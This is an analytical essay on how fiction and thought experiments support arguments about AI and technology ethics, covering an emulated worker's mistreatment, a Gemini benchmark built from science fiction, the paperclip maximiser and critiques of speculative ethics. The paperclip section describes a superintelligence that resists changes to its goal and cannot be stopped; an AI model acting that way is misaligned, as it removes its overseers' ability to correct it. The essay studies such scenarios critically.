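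Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They say they are not predicting how a typical emulation would fare.

Bradley and Saad criticize attitudes that people already have. Most people in the story ignore or dismiss the possibility that Emma is conscious, because she promises to be useful and because opinion follows political allegiance. Employees who raise the subject tend to leave the company quietly. Bradley and Saad compare this to the way people have ignored consciousness in animals. They also address people who work on AI safety. OpenMind confines Emma, watches her and modifies her goals, all standard methods in existing and foreseeable alignment work. Readers who have thought of these methods only as precautions now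 have to consider how they affect an AI that may be conscious.

Bradley and Saad say they set the story so far away because nobody will have a useful emulation to sell soon, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount its interests, as companies and users might with language models. The paper follows Suvin's trip out and back, except that Bradley and Saad write the return themselves. Its last part introduces Antony, a descendant of today's language models living in 2030, and applies the same complaints to his case. They note that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has hired somebody to work on AI welfare, so the present already differs a little from the story. If other companies did the same and gave such people real power, the criticism would lose some of its force.

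The story also assumes strong scientific evidence that a perfect emulation would have experiences like those of the brain it copies. That in turn assumes that experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, whatever they are made of. People who think consciousness requires biology would disagree, but Bradley and Saad find their view poorly supported. They cite a 2020 survey in which 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI, and 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

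Their argument doesn't depend on winning this dispute. They think it would be unreasonable to put the probability that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. A lower figure would require being more than 99 per cent sure that Emma has no such interests, which is hard to justify when the experts are so divided. OpenMind's final round of tests takes about ten billion subjective years, so even at 1 per cent the expected amount is 0.01 × 10 billion, or 100 million years of conscious life under these conditions.

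Antony is a harder case because he is less like us. Bradley and Saad stipulate that he has several features that current theories associate with consciousness, including a global workspace (a central hub that broadcasts information to the rest of the system). They accept that most AI systems of his generation may lack all such features. How far the complaints about Emma apply to a real language model therefore depends on how closely that model resembles Antony, which the story cannot settle.

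OpenMind might reply that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer, with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. OpenMind might instead shape her to welcome what happens to her. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza invented such a being, a conscious space probe that longs to dive into the Sun and takes intense pleasure in doing it. But the probe has its values from the start, whereas OpenMind has to train Emma to have hers, and she could not have consented to the training that made her willing.

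### Turning stories into test questions

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used fiction to test a real AI system. They had Google's language model Gemini list 824 films, television series, novels and science books in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each decision, Gemini described the situation from the machine's point of view, recorded what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

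Gemini retold "Runaround" from memory, and one of its two published retellings swaps the Second and Third Laws. Sermanet and colleagues argue that an altered dilemma is still a dilemma. That is reasonable for testing a model, but the swap would ruin the story as a test of Asimov's laws.

The evaluation used 51 questions from six works, with 264 answers. Three people marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral, and the main results cover only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Gemini then judged the same answers, sometimes with a "constitution" (a list of written rules) in its prompt. In a second round, Gemini was prompted to swap its understanding of good and bad.

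| Who or what decided | Agreement with the raters | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | – |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after it had amended them once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from fiction and amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

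Part of the rise from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent may come from a change in the question rather than from the written rules themselves. Without rules, Gemini had to say whether an answer was desirable, whereas with rules it had to say whether the answer broke them, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is usually easier. Gemini reached 91.0 per cent with a single vague line, and also with Asimov's laws, whose failures his stories describe. The further rise to 95.8 per cent amounts to nine answers out of 189.

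The second round gives better evidence that detailed rules can help. If a rule forbids leaving a fenced area, a model that has swapped good and bad can still detect whether somebody left. "Do what is best for humanity" provides no such concrete test. However, the list that held up best is more than 300,000 characters long, which is a lot to check.

A good score shows that Gemini can recognise the choice that three people would prefer in a fairly clear case. It doesn't show that Gemini would make that choice while controlling a robot, because it was grading answers that it had also written. The 21.2 per cent is also a low bar, because writers need machines to go wrong to create a plot.

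Sermanet and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion about the AI that turns the world into paperclips. Gemini rejected that plan even when they tried to persuade it, so they suggest that a broadly capable AI would have too much common sense to make such a mistake. They think this challenges the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. But Bostrom's AI could understand what its makers wanted and pursue paperclips anyway, so passing a test of understanding isn't evidence against the thesis.

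One of Gemini's supposed errors concerns *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". Scientists are about to dissect two artificial people, one of whom describes feeling terror. All three raters accepted the answer in which this character passively lets them proceed. Using one of the long lists of rules, Gemini produced an objection that dissection would seriously harm both, which the benchmark marked as wrong. Sermanet and colleagues call this a complicated philosophical question that needs more study. The raters were saying how they wanted a machine to behave, not what scientists may do to it. Still, developers who trained a model to score well here would be teaching it the attitude that Bradley and Saad wrote Emma's story to expose.

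### How likely each future has to be

Speedy's story can be as improbable as Asimov likes, as long as it is coherent and the laws apply to it. Likelihood matters when an engineer wants a rule that works nearly always and has to decide which failures are worth preventing.

Emma's story can be improbable too and still work as criticism, as long as people hold the attitudes it attacks and its premises about consciousness are plausible enough. But Bradley and Saad also recommend policies, including a worldwide pause on more advanced systems and a tax on using AI in ways that would be mistreatment if it has moral interests. These would be expensive, so a government would want to know how likely anything like Emma or Antony is to exist. Bradley and Saad point to rapid progress in brain scanning, but they also report that researchers have only begun to simulate a nematode worm with 302 neurons,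 and imperfectly. With so many subjective years at stake, a small probability might justify some of these measures, but the story doesn't provide an estimate of that probability.

If its scores are meant to predict behaviour, SciFi-Benchmark depends most on the likelihood of its scenarios. Its questions have to resemble the situations a robot will meet, in roughly the right proportions, though no particular plot has to come true. Suppose a robot makes a million decisions, of which 1,000 are dramatic dilemmas, and it gets 4 per cent of the dilemmas and 0.1 per cent of the ordinary decisions wrong. It would make 40 dramatic errors and 999 ordinary ones, and a test built from films would cover only the dramatic ones. The test might still be worth running if one of those 40 errors could kill somebody.

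Sermanet and colleagues accept that fiction may distract from mundane dangers, and offer their questions as a supplement to tests based on real situations. They also tested their rules on another benchmark, which includes the fiction questions but draws mostly on images from real robots and hospital reports of injuries. Rules derived from science fiction were among the best performers on this benchmark, which is better evidence of their practical value than any score on the fiction questions alone.

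## What can an invented case prove?

Speedy, Emma and the city that runs on scores are all invented, yet each is supposed to support a conclusion about something real. Philosophers have argued for decades about how that could work, mostly using much shorter stories. In a well-known one from 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up in hospital with their circulation joined to that of a famous violinist, whose kidneys have failed and who needs to use theirs. Thomson expected readers to judge that he has no right to use their kidneys.

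### Four conclusions and no probability

Thomson was attacking the principle that a right to life includes a right to whatever keeps one alive. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, describes a general pattern for such arguments, which she takes from the philosopher Sören Häggqvist. In this pattern, T is the principle under attack, C is the imagined case, and W is what the principle implies about that case.

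1. C is possible.
2. If T is true, then W would be true if C happened.
3. W would be false if C happened.
4. So T is false.

Here W is the claim that the violinist has a right to your kidneys. The story is meant to get readers to accept the third step. Anderson uses Asimov's scene with the bullies in the same way, to argue that the Three Laws are not morally acceptable. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal principle, however strange it is.

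An invented case can also support the conclusion that a certain combination is conceivable. Cooper argues that people running a thought experiment adjust their picture of the world to fit a "what if" question. On this account, the scenario is possible if and only if a consistent model can be built. In practice, people tend to stop looking for contradictions once the story reads smoothly. Most of Orwell's readers, for example, did not notice the conflict that Jameson found in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

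The other two conclusions are moral. One is that something would be wrong if it happened, as most readers will think of OpenMind's treatment of Emma. The other is that a present practice shares the feature that makes the imagined one wrong. For example, the supermarket's score, like the city's, comes without an explanation. The story cannot establish that fact about the present, so somebody has to check that the supermarket does refuse people without giving a reason.

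None of these conclusions establishes how likely the imagined case is. Thomson's argument works equally well whether the chance of waking up beside the violinist is one in ten or one in a trillion, because its first step is only that the case is possible. The judgement that OpenMind wrongs Emma doesn't depend on probability either, because it is about what would be true if she existed. To estimate a probability, people have to compare one course of events with all the others that could happen instead, and a story usually describes only one.

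### From bottles to paperclips

The best-known invented case in writing about AI is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that destroys humanity in the course of making paperclips. Its central worry is much older. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a lecture in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), rejects the popular belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice.

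Wiener worried that such machines would act faster than people could understand what they were doing. He compared them to the magic in old tales, which carries out a wish literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must check beforehand that it has the purpose they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

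*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Bostrom (2003) that does not cite Wiener, mentions the paperclips twice. In a list of ways artificial minds might differ from ours, Bostrom says it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. Later he describes how this could happen if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The AI starts turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

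The two stories warn of different failures. Wiener's factory doesn't resist its owner, who could switch it off if he knew in time, whereas Bostrom's AI would fight back. Bostrom also suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, so the danger he describes comes from a wrong goal, not from a misunderstood request.

Bostrom told the paperclip story, but he still favored building superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible. He argued that it would probably arrive sooner or later anyway, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. The overall risk therefore seemed lowest under this policy. Many people who now tell the story want the opposite, and the story is equally compatible with both policies.

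### An argument in disguise

In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that a thought experiment in science is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. On his account, it can tell us about the world only because its premises, some of them unstated, already contain knowledge about the world. The thought experiment transforms that knowledge through deductive or inductive reasoning and adds nothing else.

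One of Norton's examples shows how a convincing picture can mislead. A rod is cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size, and is then sent towards the slot at an angle and at great speed while staying parallel to the plate. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of motion. In the plate's frame of reference, the rod is therefore shorter than the slot and passes through. In the rod's frame, the plate is moving, so the slot has shrunk and the rod seems unable to pass. Because these results seem to contradict each other, people may wrongly conclude that moving objects do not really shrink.

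The mistake is the unstated assumption that the rod and slot are parallel in both frames of reference. Relativity implies that if they are parallel in the plate's frame, they are tilted relative to each other in the rod's frame, and the tilt lets the longer rod through. Norton finds the error by writing out the premises and looking for the false one.

Some philosophers think this leaves something out. James Robert Brown holds that a few special thought experiments let us perceive laws of nature directly. Norton replies that we would still need to tell true perceptions from false ones, and that we can only do this by checking the premises. Nitsche and Rodrigues object that a person who learns something from a thought experiment has hardly carried out an argument. They may be right about what goes on in the person's head. For a warning about AI, though, it is enough that somebody can write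 the argument out afterwards, because other people can then check it.

Written out, the paperclip argument has at least six premises.

| Premise | Does the story support it? | What else would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI could be far more capable than people and have a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips. | Yes, as a possibility | Arguments about whether intelligence limits what a mind can want |
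| 2. People will build an AI that capable. | No | The record of progress in AI |
| 3. By mistake, it will end up with a goal that leaves people out. | No | How training shapes what AI systems pursue |
| 4. It will collect resources and resist correction. | It only illustrates this | Reasoning about goals, and tests of real systems |
| 5. Nobody will be able to stop it. | No | Evidence about security, speed and rival AIs |
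| 6. The outcome would be terrible. | Yes, though few people need persuading | Moral argument |

The story is useful for the first premise, the orthogonality thesis. Many people assume that a very clever machine would also be wise, and a coherent description of one that isn't gives them a reason to doubt it. The fourth premise is close to the instrumental convergence thesis in *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012), which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom gives part of the reasoning in the 2003 paper. A mind whose top goal is X will not willingly change into one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He adds that this need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal. Whether it applies to a particular AI therefore depends on how that AI works, which researchers have to find out by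 studying it.

Some versions of the story need a further premise about how far and how fast a machine can improve itself. In *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), for example, the AI begins with roughly human intelligence and improves itself until it is much cleverer than people.

Suppose one reader gives each of premises 2 to 5 a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it. Multiplying the four gives 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A second reader who found the same story equally coherent might give each premise 0.3, which gives less than 1 per cent.

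Norton also points out that thought experiments come in contradictory pairs, some of which "show" that the world is finite and others that it is infinite. Bostrom provides a similar pair. In the sentence before the paperclip example, he says there is nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to be free. The two sentences are consistent as claims about what is possible, but they would conflict as predictions about the first superintelligence, and we would need evidence about the third premise to choose between them.

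### What a longer story adds

Thomson's story takes a paragraph and *Klara and the Sun* takes 300 pages, but De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* that both draw on the same psychological abilities. People use overlapping brain systems to remember their own past, imagine the future and consider what might have been. Patients with damage to one of the areas involved have trouble both recalling events and imagining themselves on a tropical beach. Philosophers and novelists take this everyday ability much further than most people do, for example by imagining different laws of nature.

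De Smedt and De Cruz think novels have an advantage because the details draw readers in and make them care. Philosophers often regard such details as distractions, but their own judgements about bare cases can be unstable. De Smedt and De Cruz cite a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which philosophers considered ways of killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Those who read about pushing or dropping the victim before diverting the trolley with a switch were more likely to judge the cases equivalent. If the order of the cases changes the answer, writers should be cautious about relying on readers' judgement of a single short case.

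However, it is not obvious that longer stories give better judgements. De Smedt and De Cruz use an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which enemies keep finding a fleet of human refugees. The leaders suspect the enemy is tracking one ship and destroy it, although it may have 1,345 passengers on board. The pursuit stops, and nearly 48,000 people survive. De Smedt and De Cruz say this "turns out to be the right (utilitarian) decision", and that viewers feel the loss involved in a way that readers of trolley cases do not. But the decision turns out to be right because the scriptwriters made the pursuit stop. In the original script the pilots could see people inside the ship, and the network had that scene cut. Viewers of the uncut version might have judged the leaders more harshly, so the moral evidence depended partly on the network's decision.

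Uckelman defends fiction as a way of arguing, and she is more interested in writing it than reading it. In her view, a good plot is an argument. The characters' desires and circumstances are the premises, and each action should follow from them. The hero's efforts are the case for a conclusion, and the villain's are the objections. A story can also fail in the ways a philosophy paper can. Tolkien could not have introduced Gandalf only when somebody had to fight the Balrog, just as a philosopher should not introduce a controversial theory on the last page to rescue the argument.

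Uckelman thinks the great advantage of fiction is that its starting points need no justification. A philosopher who wants to know what follows from an odd assumption may spend the whole paper defending it, while a novelist can simply adopt it. Against the objection that conclusions from false premises are worth little, she argues that we can still learn what would follow if the premises were true, and that people in an invented world behave much as real people do. She also compares stories to the diagrams a mathematician draws while looking for a proof, which are often left out of the published version.

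The comparison with diagrams seems right, and it supports the modest claim that writing a story can help someone find an argument. The claim about human behaviour is harder to accept as it stands, because it is a premise about the real world, and a novelist who misunderstands people will draw the wrong lesson however carefully the plot follows. The parallel between plots and arguments also fails at the end of the story, because defeating a villain in a fight does not refute the villain's reasons.

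### Margaret gets what she wanted

*Stable Strategies for Personal Development* (Stoner, 2020) is the most careful attempt to argue from a published story to a conclusion about us. The story is Eileen Gunn's "Stable Strategies for Middle Management" (1988). Margaret, an office worker who wants to be the boss, buys an insect-based genetic enhancement with her employer's support. It gives her a tongue like a stiletto and, eventually, compound eyes. At the end she bites her boss's head off and thinks this should help her career.

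Stoner expects readers to judge that the enhancement was bad for Margaret even though it worked exactly as promised. He thinks it was bad because her ambitions do not suit her, and because getting better at pursuing them makes her less likely to outgrow them. He thinks nearly all of us are in the same position, so radical enhancements, which remove human limits, would probably be a mistake for us too. At sixteen he would gladly have rebuilt his body and mind for soccer. He gave up soccer before he was eighteen, and he is relieved that nobody had offered him the chance.

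An argument by analogy depends on how alike the two cases are, and Stoner defends his analogy against several objections. Some readers will say that their own values, unlike Margaret's, have settled. In reply, he cites research from 2013 in which people of all ages said they had changed a lot in the past but expected to change little in future. Others will say that a general benefit such as a very long life would suit almost any values, whereas insect jaws suit only a few. Stoner replies that narrow enhancements are likely to come first, and that people may do better to outgrow even the wish for eternal youth.

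The "probably" in Stoner's conclusion comes from the research and from his own experience of having changed, not from the story. Gunn contributes the judgement about Margaret. The research shows only that people's values change, but Stoner's argument also requires that the later values usually suit them better. People tend to approve of whatever they have become, so their relief at having changed is weak evidence for this.

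Stoner also argues that speculation should be used to examine values, not policies, partly in answer to critics such as Alfred Nordmann, who complain about the attention ethicists give to imaginary technology. He compares misusing speculative scenarios to misusing ticking-bomb cases, in which torturing one terrorist is the only way to save a million people. Someone who would allow torture in such a case should conclude that it is permissible in some conceivable cases, but not that governments should let their agents torture anyone, because real interrogations are nothing like the example.

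### Who decides how it ends

Every story in this section ends the way its author chose. Gunn could have written about a woman who thrived in middle management, and then Stoner could not have used the story. That freedom matters little when the story is a counterexample, since one case is enough and other stories cannot undo it, but it matters much more when readers treat the ending as a finding about what such choices lead to.

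An author can also leave out whatever would spoil the lesson. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) portrays a lunar colony that has customs but no laws. De Smedt and De Cruz say it describes in detail how an anarchist society could function. They also explain how Heinlein avoids two of the hardest problems for libertarians. One is how to stop people from violating each other's rights. In the novel, the friends of a murdered man simply kill the murderer, apparently without causing many feuds. The other is what to do about fortunes that began in theft or slavery. This problem hardly arises on the Moon, because the colonists arrived as convicts and all started with nothing. The novel may show that such a society is conceivable under these conditions, but there is no existing country where everyone started with nothing.

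Readers may not notice that they have accepted an author's assumptions as facts. De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which people read stories containing information the researchers had made up. Some later said they had known it before reading the stories.

Walton thinks this kind of confusion makes science fiction an especially bad setting for thinking about machine learning, the statistical method behind most current AI. A storyteller decides what is true in the story, so a misunderstanding about real machines can become a fact there, as it does in Jeff Hewitt's story about a language model. Walton also cites *Klara and the Sun*, in which a scientist wants to open up Klara's brain to see how it works. The idea seems to come from the real problem that engineers often cannot translate the numbers inside a trained model into reasons a person could follow.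 But Klara explains herself to the reader throughout the book. Her mind is hidden only in the way that people's minds are, so a reader who relies on her will misunderstand the engineers' problem.

Walton compares recent science fiction about AI to a charming, semi-retired expert who has not kept up with the field and keeps correcting people who have. The expert still knows things that others have forgotten, but listeners cannot easily tell which parts are out of date. Walton bases this comparison on reading a few dozen stories, and does not count how many get things right. Walton also limits the criticism to one genre in one period, and accepted in January 2024 that this might soon change.

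The objection also applies to the paperclip story. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system, which suggests that somebody writes the goal down. Engineers who train a modern model mostly choose a measure of error instead, and an automatic process adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce it. Even if the engineers describe their aim perfectly, the finished model may pursue something else, if it pursues anything. Someone who knows AI only from the story might conclude that safety is a matter of careful wording, and so focus on the wrong mistake and perhaps underestimate the danger.

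### Letting other evidence decide

One reply to these objections is to use fiction only as a source of hypotheses. Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses it this way to study what a generally intelligent system would need. The paper relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people come upon an idea and how they justify it. Borges's story "The Library of Babel", for instance, anticipated the question of how symbols get their meaning, but Bakshi does not count this as support for any answer. Support has to come from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and each hypothesis needs it from at least two independent traditions.

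This rule solves most of the problem with authors, because Heinlein's control over his ending does not matter if we take only a question from him. But the rule protects readers only if the evidence sometimes rejects what the fiction proposes, and Bakshi's paper offers only weak support for that. It reduces thirty candidate requirements to twenty-three by merging those that overlapped, and Bakshi reports none that failed for lack of evidence. Seventeen of the twenty-three have not yet had the full examination. Bakshi also lists stories that anticipated later scientific problems but does not say how many stories anticipated none, so we cannot tell whether fiction is a better source of hypotheses than guessing.

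The paperclip story does better by this test than as a forecast, because it suggested specific questions that researchers can test on real systems, such as whether an AI will resist having its goal changed. But researchers can test only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed. Walton complains that science fiction keeps returning to machines that rebel and seldom gives much room to the energy AI uses or its part in economic inequality. Researchers who took all their hypotheses from such stories could test every one properly and still never study AI's energy use.

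## When does "if this happens" turn into "this will happen"?

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) makes a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought ethicists were spending too much time on mind-reading brain implants and treatments that abolish old age, and too little on technology that people were already using. He called this speculative ethics, ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were already arriving.

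### A conditional that loses its "if"

Speculative ethics relies on what Nordmann calls "if-and-then" statements. Such a statement starts with a technology that people might develop one day and moves to a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the writer treats the technology as inevitable. Nordmann writes that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

His clearest example is research on immortality. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nobody has to do anything about that today. But the statement can be shortened into an accusation that anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. The accusation doesn't follow, because nobody has shown that the treatment is possible, and a person who doubts that it is possible is not withholding it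 from anyone.

Nordmann does not quote anyone who makes the accusation in full. The anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey comes closest when he says he sees no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. His claim is about the value of a treatment that works. It could support a present duty if someone added a probability, even a small one, that such a treatment will work, but they would then have to defend that probability as a premise of the argument.

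Three of his other examples follow the same pattern. If machines can connect directly to brains, we must protect the privacy of our thoughts. If molecular manufacturing (building goods molecule by molecule) is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we must reorganise our economies for global abundance. And if machine intelligence gives machines ever more agency, we must change our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

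Nordmann objects to such statements because they depend on people believing the "if" too readily, use up ethical attention, and raise questions that nobody can make sense of.

### Credulity, and the Netherlands under water

People often believe too readily in a speculative future because they have extended a trend. In 2006, the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces recorded that paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002. The minutes suggested that such devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

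The date does not follow from the figures. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits at eight bits per letter. If the spelling device's speed multiplied by 20 every four years, as it had since 2002, it would pass 6,000 bits a minute before 2014. If it rose by 38 bits every four years instead, it would reach only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. Nordmann's more basic objection is that no existing trend leads from operating a spelling device by concentration to communicating thoughts. He thinks readers accept such projections because they have Moore's law in mind, although that law held partly because the computer industry used it as a plan.

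Another source of credulity is a reversed burden of proof. Nordmann quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom says that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concludes that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compares this argument to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison seems unfair, since Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, not to believe in it. But Nordmann is right that "nobody can rule it out" applies to far more futures than anyone could consider.

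He contrasts this with the claim that if current global warming trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. This is also a conditional about an alarming future, but nobody responded by calling for an ethics of life under water. People asked whether the trends were real, whether they would continue and what could stop them. These are questions about the present and the past, and people could ask them without assuming any scientific breakthrough.

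The same test applies to the story of the city where one company's score decides who can rent a room. A reader who asks how many landlords buy the score today, and why, is treating the story as the Dutch treated the sea. A committee that drafts rules for the city's outcasts in 2045 has skipped that step. But the contrast is less sharp than Nordmann makes it. A government that expects to lose some land to the sea has to imagine the flood in order to decide in advance who will move and who will pay.

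### Who gets the ethicists' time

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. He says that while ethicists were discussing machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change brain activity. It relieves tremors and severe depression as soon as it is switched on, but it also raises the disturbing prospect of somebody else controlling a person's moods. He also mentions the radio tags that companies were building into everyday surroundings.

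Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, add the remote monitoring of patients, which they expected to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. They were answering ethicists who thought it less harmful to raise some irrelevant concerns than to be caught unprepared, but they argue that this comparison ignores the other questions ethicists could have spent that time on. They also suspect that philosophers speculate in response to demand. Debating the ethics of a technology makes its promises more believable, so its most visionary promoters are the first to call for such debates.

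King, Whitaker and Jones argue in *Speculative Ethics* that because moral philosophers' time is scarce, how they spend it is a question of justice. People who suffer from famine or exploitation have a claim on that time. The authors' own field has an example that isn't futuristic. Ethicists argued so much about the moral status of embryos used in stem-cell research that they neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women.

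This argument is plausible, but none of these critics measures the loss. They do not count papers or know what the writers would have worked on otherwise. A philosopher who stopped writing about immortality might have turned to free will instead of radio tags. Researchers have since run survey experiments on whether reading about AI catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, but those experiments cannot show how ethicists would spend their time.

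### Judging beings unlike us

The third objection is that critics need a standard to judge whether a radically changed humanity would be better off, and Nordmann finds a fault in each candidate. A fixed human nature could serve as the standard, but history gives little reason to believe in one. Today's values are unsuitable if the change is supposed to replace them. Critics who impose those values anyway are telling future people what is good for them, but if they decline to impose any values, they are no longer doing ethics.

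Nordmann also doubts that anyone can picture an improved human being as a whole. He thinks we have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. Enthusiasts avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a collection of functions and asking for improvements to each, such as a longer life, a faster mind and less need for sleep.

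This objection is fair against anyone who promises that people merged with machines will be happier, but it is much weaker against warnings. Readers can judge that human extinction would be terrible without imagining a superhuman mind. They can also easily understand what is wrong with frightening Emma, the emulated worker in Bradley and Saad's story, until she stops having unwanted thoughts.

### Decisions that always lie ahead

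In *Lessons for the Future?*, a dissertation on debates about genetic enhancement, Schick (2014) asks how such speculation affects people's sense of what they can decide. He argues that writers first come to see a technology, such as choosing a child's genes, as inevitable. That seems to leave only two choices, accepting the research that leads there or stopping it, and few people like either. So ethicists imagine a third role, preparing rules and principles for when the technology arrives. Though still in the present, they then picture themselves making decisions in a simulated future.

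Schick calls this kind of agency illusory, because nobody knows enough about that future to prepare for it usefully. Even if we had a correct list of the next fifty years' inventions, we would not know which moral questions they will raise. He cites the bioethicist Howard Brody on the clinical thermometer, which barely changed treatment but altered the relationship between doctors and nurses. Meanwhile, people neglect decisions they could make today, and Schick calls the result an "ethics of deferment".

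Schick also doubts the usual justification. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had recommended principles for any situation that science cannot rule out, as a sort of moral insurance. If ethicists believed this, Schick says, they would have written at length about rationing food in a global famine or moving refugees out of drowned cities. They wrote about genetically enhanced children instead, and he concludes that they choose futures they find attractive. That charge does not apply well to AI, because writers on the subject dread so many of the futures they imagine.

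Schick's criticism does not apply to all preparation for the future. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, discusses large quantum computers, which do not yet exist but could undermine the security protocols that protect data. Engineers cannot rely on adjusting the machines afterwards, because the danger comes from what the machines are built to do. But people can decide to replace the protocols now, and do it, even though that decision is about an imagined future. Schick criticizes ethicists whose advice nobody can use until later, but he allows real predictions to inform present decisions, so he could accept replacing the protocols in advance.

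### Caves, antibiotics and the value of a long shot

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, and King and colleagues set out her argument to answer it. She argues that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful and others very good. We ought to find out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and that requires ethical judgement. So we ought to consider future possibilities ethically. If ethicists waited for problems to arrive, science would develop without moral guidance.

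King and colleagues accept the first premise but point out that it applies only to some possibilities. To learn which ones deserve attention, ethicists would have to examine all of them, and the possibilities are endless. Roache resists solving this problem by ignoring whatever is very unlikely. She imagines a child trapped in a cave who is probably already dead. Most people would be horrified if the rescuers stayed at home because the odds were poor.

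King and colleagues change the case so that there are several children in different caves and too few rescuers. In their version, a team should search first where it is most likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 30 per cent in one cave and 2 per cent in another. With one child in each, the team should start with the first. But if the second cave holds 50 children, who will all live or all die, the expected number saved there is 0.02 × 50 = 1, against 0.3 in the first. The revised case shows that rescuers must choose between caves, but larger stakes can still favour the less likely rescue, which is close to what Roache wanted to show.

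How much good the effort would do if the danger is real matters at least as much. If the rescuers have no map of the second cave, and searching now would find the children only one time in ten, the expected number falls to 0.1 and searching the first cave is again the better choice. In effect, Schick argues that ethicists never have the equivalent of a map, while Roache seems to think that they often have one or can draw one.

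Roache's other example is bacteria that resist every antibiotic, which she describes as a future problem that we are right to work on now. King and colleagues object that this is a present problem, because resistant bacteria are already killing people. But they concede that preparing for total resistance would be right even if it brought no benefit today. Roache grants that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. The remaining disagreement is mainly about where to start. King and colleagues would prioritize current and imminent problems, while Roache would first ask what is most valuable.

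The Human Genome Project offers some evidence that early ethics can be useful even when the forecast is bad. Francis Collins, one of its leaders, predicted in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genetic tests. King and colleagues report that this had not happened at the level he described. The project spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including the use of genetic information by employers and insurers. King and colleagues think this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws, although the timing was wrong. Schick considers the programme misconceived, but a rule about what an insurer may do with a test result is useful as soon as any tests exist.

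### Exploring without advising

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who studies technology assessment, suggests treating this kind of speculation as exploration. He would let philosophers examine distant futures as long as they state how much is known about each one and do not present the results as applied ethics. Grunwald also holds that people can intervene only in the present. An imagined future matters because it guides what they do now, so Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, study the images of the future that people have today.

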